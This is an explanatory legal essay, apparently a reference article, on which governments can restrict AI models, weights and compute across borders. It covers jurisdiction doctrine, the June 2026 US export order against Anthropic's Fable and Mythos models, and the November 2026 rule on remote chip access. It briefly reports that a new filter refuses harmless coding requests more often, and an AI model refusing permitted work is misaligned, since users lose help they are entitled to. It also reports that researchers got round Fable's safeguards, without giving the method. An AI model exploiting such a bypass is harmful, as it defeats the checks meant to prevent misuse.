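# Who may issue and enforce cross-border orders restricting AI models, weights and compute

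## What a cross-border restriction order is and what limits its reach

A restriction order is a binding instruction from a public authority to limit, suspend, withdraw or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the files that contain it, or the computing hardware behind it. The order crosses borders when it takes effect in a country whose authorities had no part in it. This happens easily with AI because a company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it to customers in dozens more, while depending on chips that a few firms make elsewhere. A government anywhere along that chain can interrupt the service for people it does not govern.

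The United States has begun to use this power. In June 2026 its Commerce Department barred the American developer Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two of its models without a licence. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the restriction by 1 July. In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, extended its rules to data centres abroad that rent out advanced chips to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop those companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through third countries. Neither measure settled who should hold this power or how far it extends.

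### What an order restricts

An order can target access to a model, the model's weights, or compute. These behave very differently once someone tries to restrict them.

Access means the ability to send a model a request and get an answer, normally over the internet. The user never holds the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of the leading American models stay inside the United States while people all over the world use the models through cloud services and other firms' products built on them. Because the developer controls the servers, it can cut off access within hours and restore it just as fast. A cutoff can also affect more than account holders. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that their internal tools and automated agents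 may be passing requests to a restricted model without any employee logging in.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture (the design of the network), they make a working copy that anyone with enough hardware can run without the developer's permission. An order restricting weights therefore governs copying, moving or deleting a file, and it works only while few people hold that file. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, an order to the developer cannot recover the copies. US export rules reflected this limit. In January 2025 the United States created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the category excluded published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. Four months later the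 government announced that it would not enforce the rules that created the category, and it formally removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Compute is the chips, servers and cloud services that developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical objects from a small number of makers, so a government can count them and stop them at a port. Computing power is harder to control because a customer can rent it from a data centre in another country without taking delivery of any hardware. An order restricting compute also takes away the customer's means of running any model, including harmless ones.

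The legal lines between these objects are less clear than the technical ones. In its June letter, Commerce treated a model itself as a controlled item and giving someone access to it as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls both positions novel. The distinction matters because a statute that gives an authority power over chips or files doesn't automatically give it power over a service.

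### The forms an order takes

A *licence requirement* forbids an act unless the authority permits it beforehand. It can be one of the harshest forms in practice, although it looks like the mildest. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everybody. A *suspension of access* is directly intended to cut off access for a time, and it leaves the model intact.

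*Withdrawal* and *recall* are terms from product-safety law that the EU's AI Act defines separately. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. The difference nearly disappears for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can do both by shutting off access. It is large for weights on a customer's own machines, where a recall may depend on the customer's cooperation.

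A *shutdown* goes further than any of these because it stops the model from running at all, even for the developer's own staff. A *limit on training* concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. An authority might halt a training run or cap its compute. A *denial of chips or cloud service* is usually addressed to a supplier instead of the developer, who may learn of it when a delivery fails to arrive.

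### Four roles behind an order

A cross-border restriction order requires someone to establish the facts, by testing the model or investigating an incident, and someone with legal authority to issue the order. Someone must then execute it, which may mean fining a company, seizing servers or only checking that the developer has switched the model off. Someone, normally a court, may also have to review whether the order was lawful and supported by the facts, either before or after it takes effect.

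A single agency may do nearly all of this, but more often several bodies share the roles, sometimes in ways that the formal title of a measure conceals. BIS issued the November 2026 rule on data centres, but its announcement describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, takes that wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Private companies do much of the fact-finding. An exporter has to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information.

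Testing a model and ordering its restriction are separate roles that are often confused. A proposal for an international institute to test dangerous models doesn't specify who would issue the order after a bad test result. A government that trusts the institute's tests may still refuse to take instructions from its board.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three parts, because different rules govern each. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law:

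- **Jurisdiction to prescribe** is authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct.
- **Jurisdiction to adjudicate** is authority to apply law to persons or things, in particular through courts and administrative tribunals.
- **Jurisdiction to enforce** is authority to use the state's power to compel compliance.

*Jurisdiction and MNE Regulation*, on the law of multinational companies, notes that any branch of government can prescribe, adjudicate or enforce. Prescribing includes issuing executive orders and administrative rules, as Kaczorowska-Ireland shows in *Jurisdiction* with a passage from the earlier Restatement (Third). A minister who writes to a single company to say it now needs a licence is therefore prescribing. Enforcement begins when officials collect a penalty or seize a server.

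The classic authority on the limits of each power is the *Lotus* case of 1927. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch at the time of the collision, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The two governments submitted the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, which decided for Turkey.

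In its judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice limited a state's power to enforce its laws abroad more strictly than its power to make laws that apply there. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule of custom or treaty permits it. But a state acting within its own territory may apply its laws to people, property and acts abroad, with "a wide measure of discretion" that only specific prohibitions limit. Turkey could punish conduct on a French ship because the effects fell on a Turkish one, and it could arrest Demons because he had come ashore. If he had stayed in Marseille, Turkish law might still have applied to him, but Turkish police could not have gone there to arrest him.

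The *Lotus* rule that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission still stands. Lawyers have since narrowed the freedom *Lotus* gave states to regulate conduct abroad, and most now look for a positive link between the state and whatever it regulates. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists the usual links: conduct or things within the territory, conduct abroad that has or is intended to have substantial effects there, the activities of the state's own nationals anywhere, and certain acts against its security. The Restatement (Fourth) bases them all on a "genuine connection" between the state and the subject of the regulation. Ryngaert complains that it leaves this idea too vague, and asks whether a payment between two foreigners is connected to the United States merely because it passes through an American bank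 in dollars. One could ask the same about a foreign company whose model runs on foreign servers containing an American chip.

There is also disagreement about whether a state with a genuine connection must still hold back when its order would do unreasonable damage to another state's interests. The Restatement (Third) treated this restraint as a requirement of customary international law. The Restatement (Fourth) treats reasonableness only as a guide to reading American statutes. Ryngaert argues that, on this approach, an interference may count as reasonable because it serves a legitimate American interest, even where foreign interests outweigh it. He accepts that governments have not behaved consistently enough to make reasonableness a customary rule, but he would still derive it from broader principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. On his view, a government cutting off an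 AI model that foreign hospitals rely on would have to consider the harm to their patients, while on the narrower American view it might not.

An order can also fail in the issuing country's own courts. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, so an official who issues a worldwide order needs a statute that applies worldwide. But if a federal statute plainly conflicts with international law, American courts apply the statute, and the foreign government can only object through diplomacy.

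### How a domestic order has effects abroad

If a state can't enforce on foreign soil, its orders need some other way of producing results there. There are five.

The most direct way for an order to reach across borders is through its addressee, the company or person it commands. Commerce's June letter covered exports of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. American officials could enforce this without acting abroad because the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties against a company they could easily reach.

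A state can also regulate conduct abroad through a controlled item. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need fresh American authorisation if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer. The United States is thus prescribing rules for a foreigner abroad. Data centres that were already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days or, in the words that Morrison Foerster quotes, "face future export restrictions". That threat stays within the *Lotus* limit because the United States can refuse to ship more chips without acting outside its own territory.

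A regulator can use access to its market in a similar way. It tells a foreign developer to meet its conditions or stop selling there, and a developer that values those customers may change the product for everyone, since running two versions costs more. This is weaker against a developer that doesn't need the market, because it can leave.

The remaining two routes, help from another state and a treaty, depend on consent. Another state can carry out the order with its own officials under its own law, but only if it chooses to, and courts generally decline to enforce a foreign government's regulatory commands on their own initiative. A treaty can require a state to help, and it can also provide the permissive rule that *Lotus* requires before one state's officials act on another's territory.

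### An example with four states

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters and staff in State A. It keeps one copy of its model's weights on its own servers there and a second in a local company's data centre in State B. Its customers use the model over the internet from State C, where the developer has no office or assets. A factory in State D made the chips and shipped them last year. The developer has never published the weights. One of these four governments decides that the model is dangerous, and none of the others agrees.

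| State | What it can compel alone | What it cannot compel alone |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | The developer to stop all service and delete both copies; seizure of the servers in A | The data-centre company in B, if the developer has lost control of that copy |
| B (second host) | The data centre to disconnect or hand over the servers in B | Anything about the copy in A |
| C (users) | Local customers, resellers and network operators to stop using or carrying the service | Deletion of the weights; payment of a fine, unless the developer has assets in C |
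| D (chips) | Its own manufacturers to stop selling and servicing chips | The switching-off of chips already installed in A and B |

State A is in by far the strongest position. Its order reaches the copy in B without B's help, because the people who hold the passwords live in A and can be imprisoned there. State B can empty one data centre, but the developer may send C's traffic to the servers in A if they have the capacity. State C may well have jurisdiction to prescribe, since the developer's conduct has substantial effects on its territory. In practice, though, it can only close its own market, and imperfectly, because some users will disguise their location. State D can do very little about the current service, but it has power over the next generation of chips and so over the next large training run.

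Suppose instead that B, C and D all act and A refuses. The copy in B stops running, C's customers lose the service, and the developer can't buy new chips from D. The model still runs in A, for users in A and in every country that has not blocked it. Only A can end the service everywhere with one order, and only while the developer keeps control of the weights. Once the developer has published them, or a thief has copied them, A loses that power and each state can reach only the machines and people in its own territory.

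In real supply chains, the roles of the lettered states overlap. A state can act as D without having a chip factory, because the United States also claims export jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology, and the November 2026 rule kept that claim worldwide for advanced chips. So when the developer is American, the United States is both A and much of D.

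### The candidates and their quarrel

There are six competing answers to who should issue these orders. The first is the developer's home government, which has the most control over the company. The second is the government that controls the chips, which can put pressure on developers it has no other power over. The third is a domestic emergency agency with statutory power to shut models down, which would be an alternative to using old export laws. The fourth is the regulator of the market where people use the model, which is responsible for the people the model may harm. Fifth, states could agree to recognise one another's orders, so that one state's order takes effect in another without a new decision there. Sixth, states could give the power to an international body.

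Two disputes arise in all six. The first is whether an order legally binds anyone outside the issuing state or only affects them in practice. A data-centre owner in state B who ignores an order from state A may be breaking a law that applies to him or only declining a foreign government's request, and the courts of A and B could disagree about which. The second is whether a judge should have to authorise an order before it takes effect. Some favour this because a mistaken shutdown can harm many people within hours. Others would let the authority act at once and go to court afterwards, because a dangerous model can do its damage just as quickly.

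## The developer's home government: export licensing applied to an AI model

The case for giving this power to the developer's home government is mostly practical. That government, like State A in the earlier example, can end a service everywhere with one order to a company within its reach. It also has intelligence agencies that can check a report of danger while the details are still secret. In June 2026 Amazon told American officials that its researchers had found a weakness in a new Anthropic model. Digital Today reports that the administration had the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, review the finding before acting. A regulator in Brussels or Seoul could hardly have got that help on the same day. The model was offline within five hours of the formal order.

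Anthropic accepts part of this case. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, endorses a government power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether export law already grants the power and whether officials used it properly.

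### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had heavy protections against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials during a call about another subject that his researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's most advanced models, not only Anthropic's.

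The government made its first demand by phone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which draws on sources from both sides, reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they called at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which they did not describe. Anthropic let the deadline pass. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline, and took effect immediately. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts conflate the two demands. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, states that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter itself.

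Lutnick's letter required a licence for foreign persons, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

Anthropic and the government still disagree about how serious the weakness was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic says that the technique exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work, and that several less capable models could do the same. These claims rest on the company's own testing, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was out of proportion, and Spencer Fane mentions an open letter from more than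 80 cybersecurity executives who thought the threat was overstated. The NSA reportedly found the evidence sufficient, but its reasons are not public. If Anthropic's tests are right, there is also a limit to what a home government can achieve, because one of the models that matched Fable was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Commerce cannot order Moonshot to withdraw it.

Talks in Washington had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, but on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable stayed, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

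The order had never formally barred American companies from using Mythos. But large companies employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell those employees from their colleagues. In practice, the export control therefore worked as a domestic licensing system, with Commerce deciding which American organisations could have the model.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce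 reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about which further partners could have Mythos.

### The two provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement immediately, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Those letters usually concern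 particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

It cited two legal authorities. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute on exports with both civilian and military uses. The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS makes and enforces under that statute.

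Section 4817 allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). That subsection requires the President to lead a process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State that includes a period for public comment. Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable or Mythos. Commerce could reply that Congress meant interim controls for emergencies, when there is no time to collect comments. But the text presents interim controls as one way of controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and it contains no exception for technology not yet identified.

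Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control anything that section 1702(b) of the same title protects, including "informational materials", which Congress exempted from economic sanctions to protect the free flow of information. The exemption therefore limits any control that rests on section 4817. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as a limit that sanctions law has and the EAR lack, which may be true of the EAR in general but not of these controls. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce might lose its authority under section 4817 altogether.

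Under section 744.22(b) of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau may tell a single company, without prior consultation, that it needs a licence for "any item subject to the EAR". There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will serve the military-intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. Commerce can argue for a worldwide order because these services may be operating anywhere. A Russian officer, for example, can open an account from Portugal. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but it considers a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented.

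The regulation also defines the forbidden use more narrowly than its name suggests. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US munitions list, or in certain other military categories, in support of one of these services. The definition would cover a Russian intelligence officer's use of Fable to develop something on the munitions list, but not to summarise newspapers. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so it is unclear which uses Commerce had in mind.

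BIS reviews licence applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so an application was unlikely to succeed. Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiating instead.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions give Commerce power over exports and related transfers, so it can rely on them only if Anthropic was exporting something. An export ordinarily means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. But if someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat this as a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an American firm that shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in Texas is treated as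 having exported them to Iran. For foreign users inside the United States, the question is therefore whether Anthropic *releases* its model by letting them use it.

Suppose an engineer in Seoul asks Fable to check a program for errors. Her question goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back text. The weights stay on the server, and she does not see them, the model's source code, or the design of the network. The same is true if she flies to San Francisco and asks again.

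BIS's own rules make it hard to describe this as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Potential access to the technology does not count, and even a brief look at an item may not. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports. A foreigner in Texas can therefore run a program that contains controlled know-how without this counting as an export to her country, although a skilled person could reverse-engineer some of the know-how.

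BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website. In them, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Companies built their compliance systems on that advice. BIS can change its position, but one would expect it to explain the change, and Lutnick did not.

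In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote his letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from it that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. I would not rely heavily on that inference alone, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has, but it is consistent with what BIS had been telling companies.

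The government has better arguments than those in its letter. The export lawyer Loveless observes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods. A model that can find and exploit software flaws has the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern. On this view, if Anthropic would need a licence to email a hacking manual abroad, it should also need one to offer a service that writes such a manual on request.

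Commerce could also argue that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models in this way. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to object code. If running a program is not a release just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, then using a model should not be a release just because someone could distill it. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it would be a much stronger reason to restrict bulk users than to stop the engineer in Seoul from asking one question.

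Rozenshtein's theory avoids the problem of release by focusing on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreigner such information, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it to her. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it works only for dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the weakness.

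Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not rely on this theory in the letter. Lutnick restricted "the Mythos or Fable models", not particular outputs, and he identified no controlled item that the outputs would help anyone develop. Banning answers the model has not yet written also looks like banning potential access, which BIS had said was not a release.

The letter had a stronger legal basis for restricting Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights. The weights are the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release. But Rozenshtein notes that these employees were among the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce exempted them for Mythos two weeks later.

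Specialists disagree about how much this weakens the order. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about ordinary users, given BIS's past advice. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued, but no court had ruled on the point before Lutnick lifted the controls.

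### How officials made the decision

Commerce did not publish the letter, and its wording became public only when Bloomberg obtained a copy. S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the process at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not require their formal approval.

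Whether he was right depends on which authority supported the letter. Section 744.22(b) does not mention other departments. Section 4817 requires the government to identify the technology through an interagency process, so Commerce cannot easily rely on that section and skip the process. Other parts of government were involved informally. Bessent dealt with Amazon, and the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. But no procedure required these agencies to record their views or gave them a chance to object.

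Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on Jassy's call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the missing explanation harder to excuse, though it does not prove that CAISI opposed the order, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

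Members of Congress had asked for that explanation within a week of the shutdown. On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked who could restore access, on what criteria, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817. The members cited paragraph (b)(2)(B) for this duty, although the public-comment requirement is in subsection (a).

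They asked for a reply by 26 June, and no written reply appears to be public. Kessler answered the question about interagency review in testimony. The closest thing to an answer about other models is an unnamed official's remark to Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. Nobody has published the standard for deciding when a model reaches that level.

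The official's remark fits badly with the administration's formal policy. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Companies do seem to be aware of this. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request. A home government with this power may rarely need to use it, which makes its orders quick and effective but leaves very little for a court or legislature to examine.

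### The abandoned control on model weights

Under a published rule, developers would have known in advance which models needed a licence. The United States had issued one for model weights in January 2025, under category 4E091. In May 2025, however, Commerce announced that it would rescind the wider regulation containing that category, saying the regulation would have "stifled American innovation". Several writers in June 2026 therefore described the control as gone, while Mayer Brown and Reddie called it unenforced. Either way, Commerce was not applying it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

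Enforcing that rule would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted, because the rule governed who could receive the weights, and Fable's ordinary users never received them.

No replacement appears to have been published. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place the most capable models in category 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet permanently classified, and state the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then have the same notice, and a rival could see whether Commerce was treating one company more harshly than another. But a listing only identifies which items need an export licence. Commerce would still have to explain why a foreigner who types a question into Fable is receiving an export, unless Congress enacts the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

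## The government that controls the chips: orders over hardware and cloud computing

The US Commerce Department can make it harder for Moonshot AI to get chips for its next model, even though it cannot order the company to withdraw Kimi K2.7. This is the main argument for giving the power to restrict AI across borders to whichever government controls the hardware. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips sold on the open market. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of these firms can restrict a developer that has no staff, customers or assets on its territory.

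Officials can also count the chips in a data centre and add up their computing power without having to settle how dangerous a weakness is, as Anthropic and the government never did with Fable's. But the total doesn't show what the customer is doing with the chips.

### How American law follows a chip made abroad

The American claim over certain foreign-made goods rests on the *foreign direct product rule*. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* sets out its terms, which for an AI chip come down to four questions:

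1. **How did the factory make it?** The chip must be the direct product of American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It need not contain any American parts or ever enter the United States.
2. **What is it?** It must belong to a listed category, in this case advanced AI chips.
3. **Where is it going, and who is involved?** Some versions of the rule apply only to certain destinations or to deals with named companies. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide.
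4. **Does this transaction need a licence?** The first three answers only make the chip "subject to the EAR". Whether the seller needs permission depends on separate rules about the destination, the customer and the use.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls even the basic rule "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". In December 2024 BIS extended it to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told exporters to presume that foreign chipmaking machines contain one.

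In the earlier four-state example, suppose that State D's factory uses American design software and machines, and that the United States has no other link to the case. D's government does not object to the factory selling to the data centre in B. The chip is still subject to the EAR when it leaves D and, according to The National Law Review, remains so after someone builds it into a foreign server. If BIS decides that the developer in A is a threat, it can put the developer on its Entity List, a public list of companies that nobody may supply with specified American-controlled items without a licence. The factory in D and the server company in B would then need an American licence to sell the developer new chips.

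BIS would have restricted a company in A without the consent of any of the four governments. If the factory in D ignored the rule, BIS could cut it off from American software, machines and spare parts, which is a serious threat to any advanced chipmaker.

In January 2025 the United States briefly claimed power over AI models as well as chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a rule, issued alongside a control on model weights, that in effect treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a plant and the weights trained there as its product. A Brazilian company that trained a very large closed model in São Paulo on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights abroad. Both the rule and the control on weights are gone, so the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing now covers the hardware but not the models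 trained on it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS issued the November 2026 rule in response to the growth of chip rental in countries near China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so BIS collects public comments after the rule is in force.

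| Part of the rule | What needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Supplying advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of computing power | Data centres that provide the power only for commercial recommender systems, if the supplier reports this to BIS |
| Five countries | Sending advanced chips or servers to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use | Recipients with a US headquarters or parent, if the supplier reports monthly |
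| Chip factories | Transfers of certain advanced chips by manufacturers and packaging firms, to any destination | Chips from designers that BIS has approved or that qualify as authorised |

The restricted companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is measured in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, doubled and then multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review puts an Nvidia H100 at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Under the abandoned 2025 regulation, a customer could have bought more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

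WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the combined computing power that all restricted customers receive at one data centre or at several linked ones. Ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would therefore exceed the threshold. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company. It applies to foreign data centres that American companies run, but not to any data centre inside the United States. For example, if a Shanghai company's rental of computing power in Johor required a licence, the same rental in Virginia would not require one under this rule.

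The most ambitious part of the American controls covers chips that have already been delivered. Suppose a data centre in Norway bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for Norwegian customers and now wants to rent 800 of them to the company from Shanghai. The operator needs an American licence even though no chip moves and no American company takes part, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)".

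WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. Even so, BIS has a stronger argument here than it had over Fable. The Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and the Norwegian operator possesses a controlled item. The engineer in Seoul who typed a question into Fable never possessed one.

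BIS has a weaker case for requiring licences for services that already existed. The 90-day period for getting one ends on 17 February 2027. The requirement covers data centres that supply "significant" computing power to restricted companies, but WilmerHale points out that the rule neither defines "significant" nor identifies the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

BIS also maintains that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. A 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that these words have always included a foreign data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power. BIS advises violators to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks BIS's interpretation as retroactive, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing.

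Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) includes concerns about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among BIS's reasons for the rule. But the licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, not on what a model can do. A Chinese weather service could therefore need a licence. A British developer training a dangerous model in London would not, so BIS would have to use another power, such as the Entity List, to stop that developer.

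### Who in Washington gives the orders

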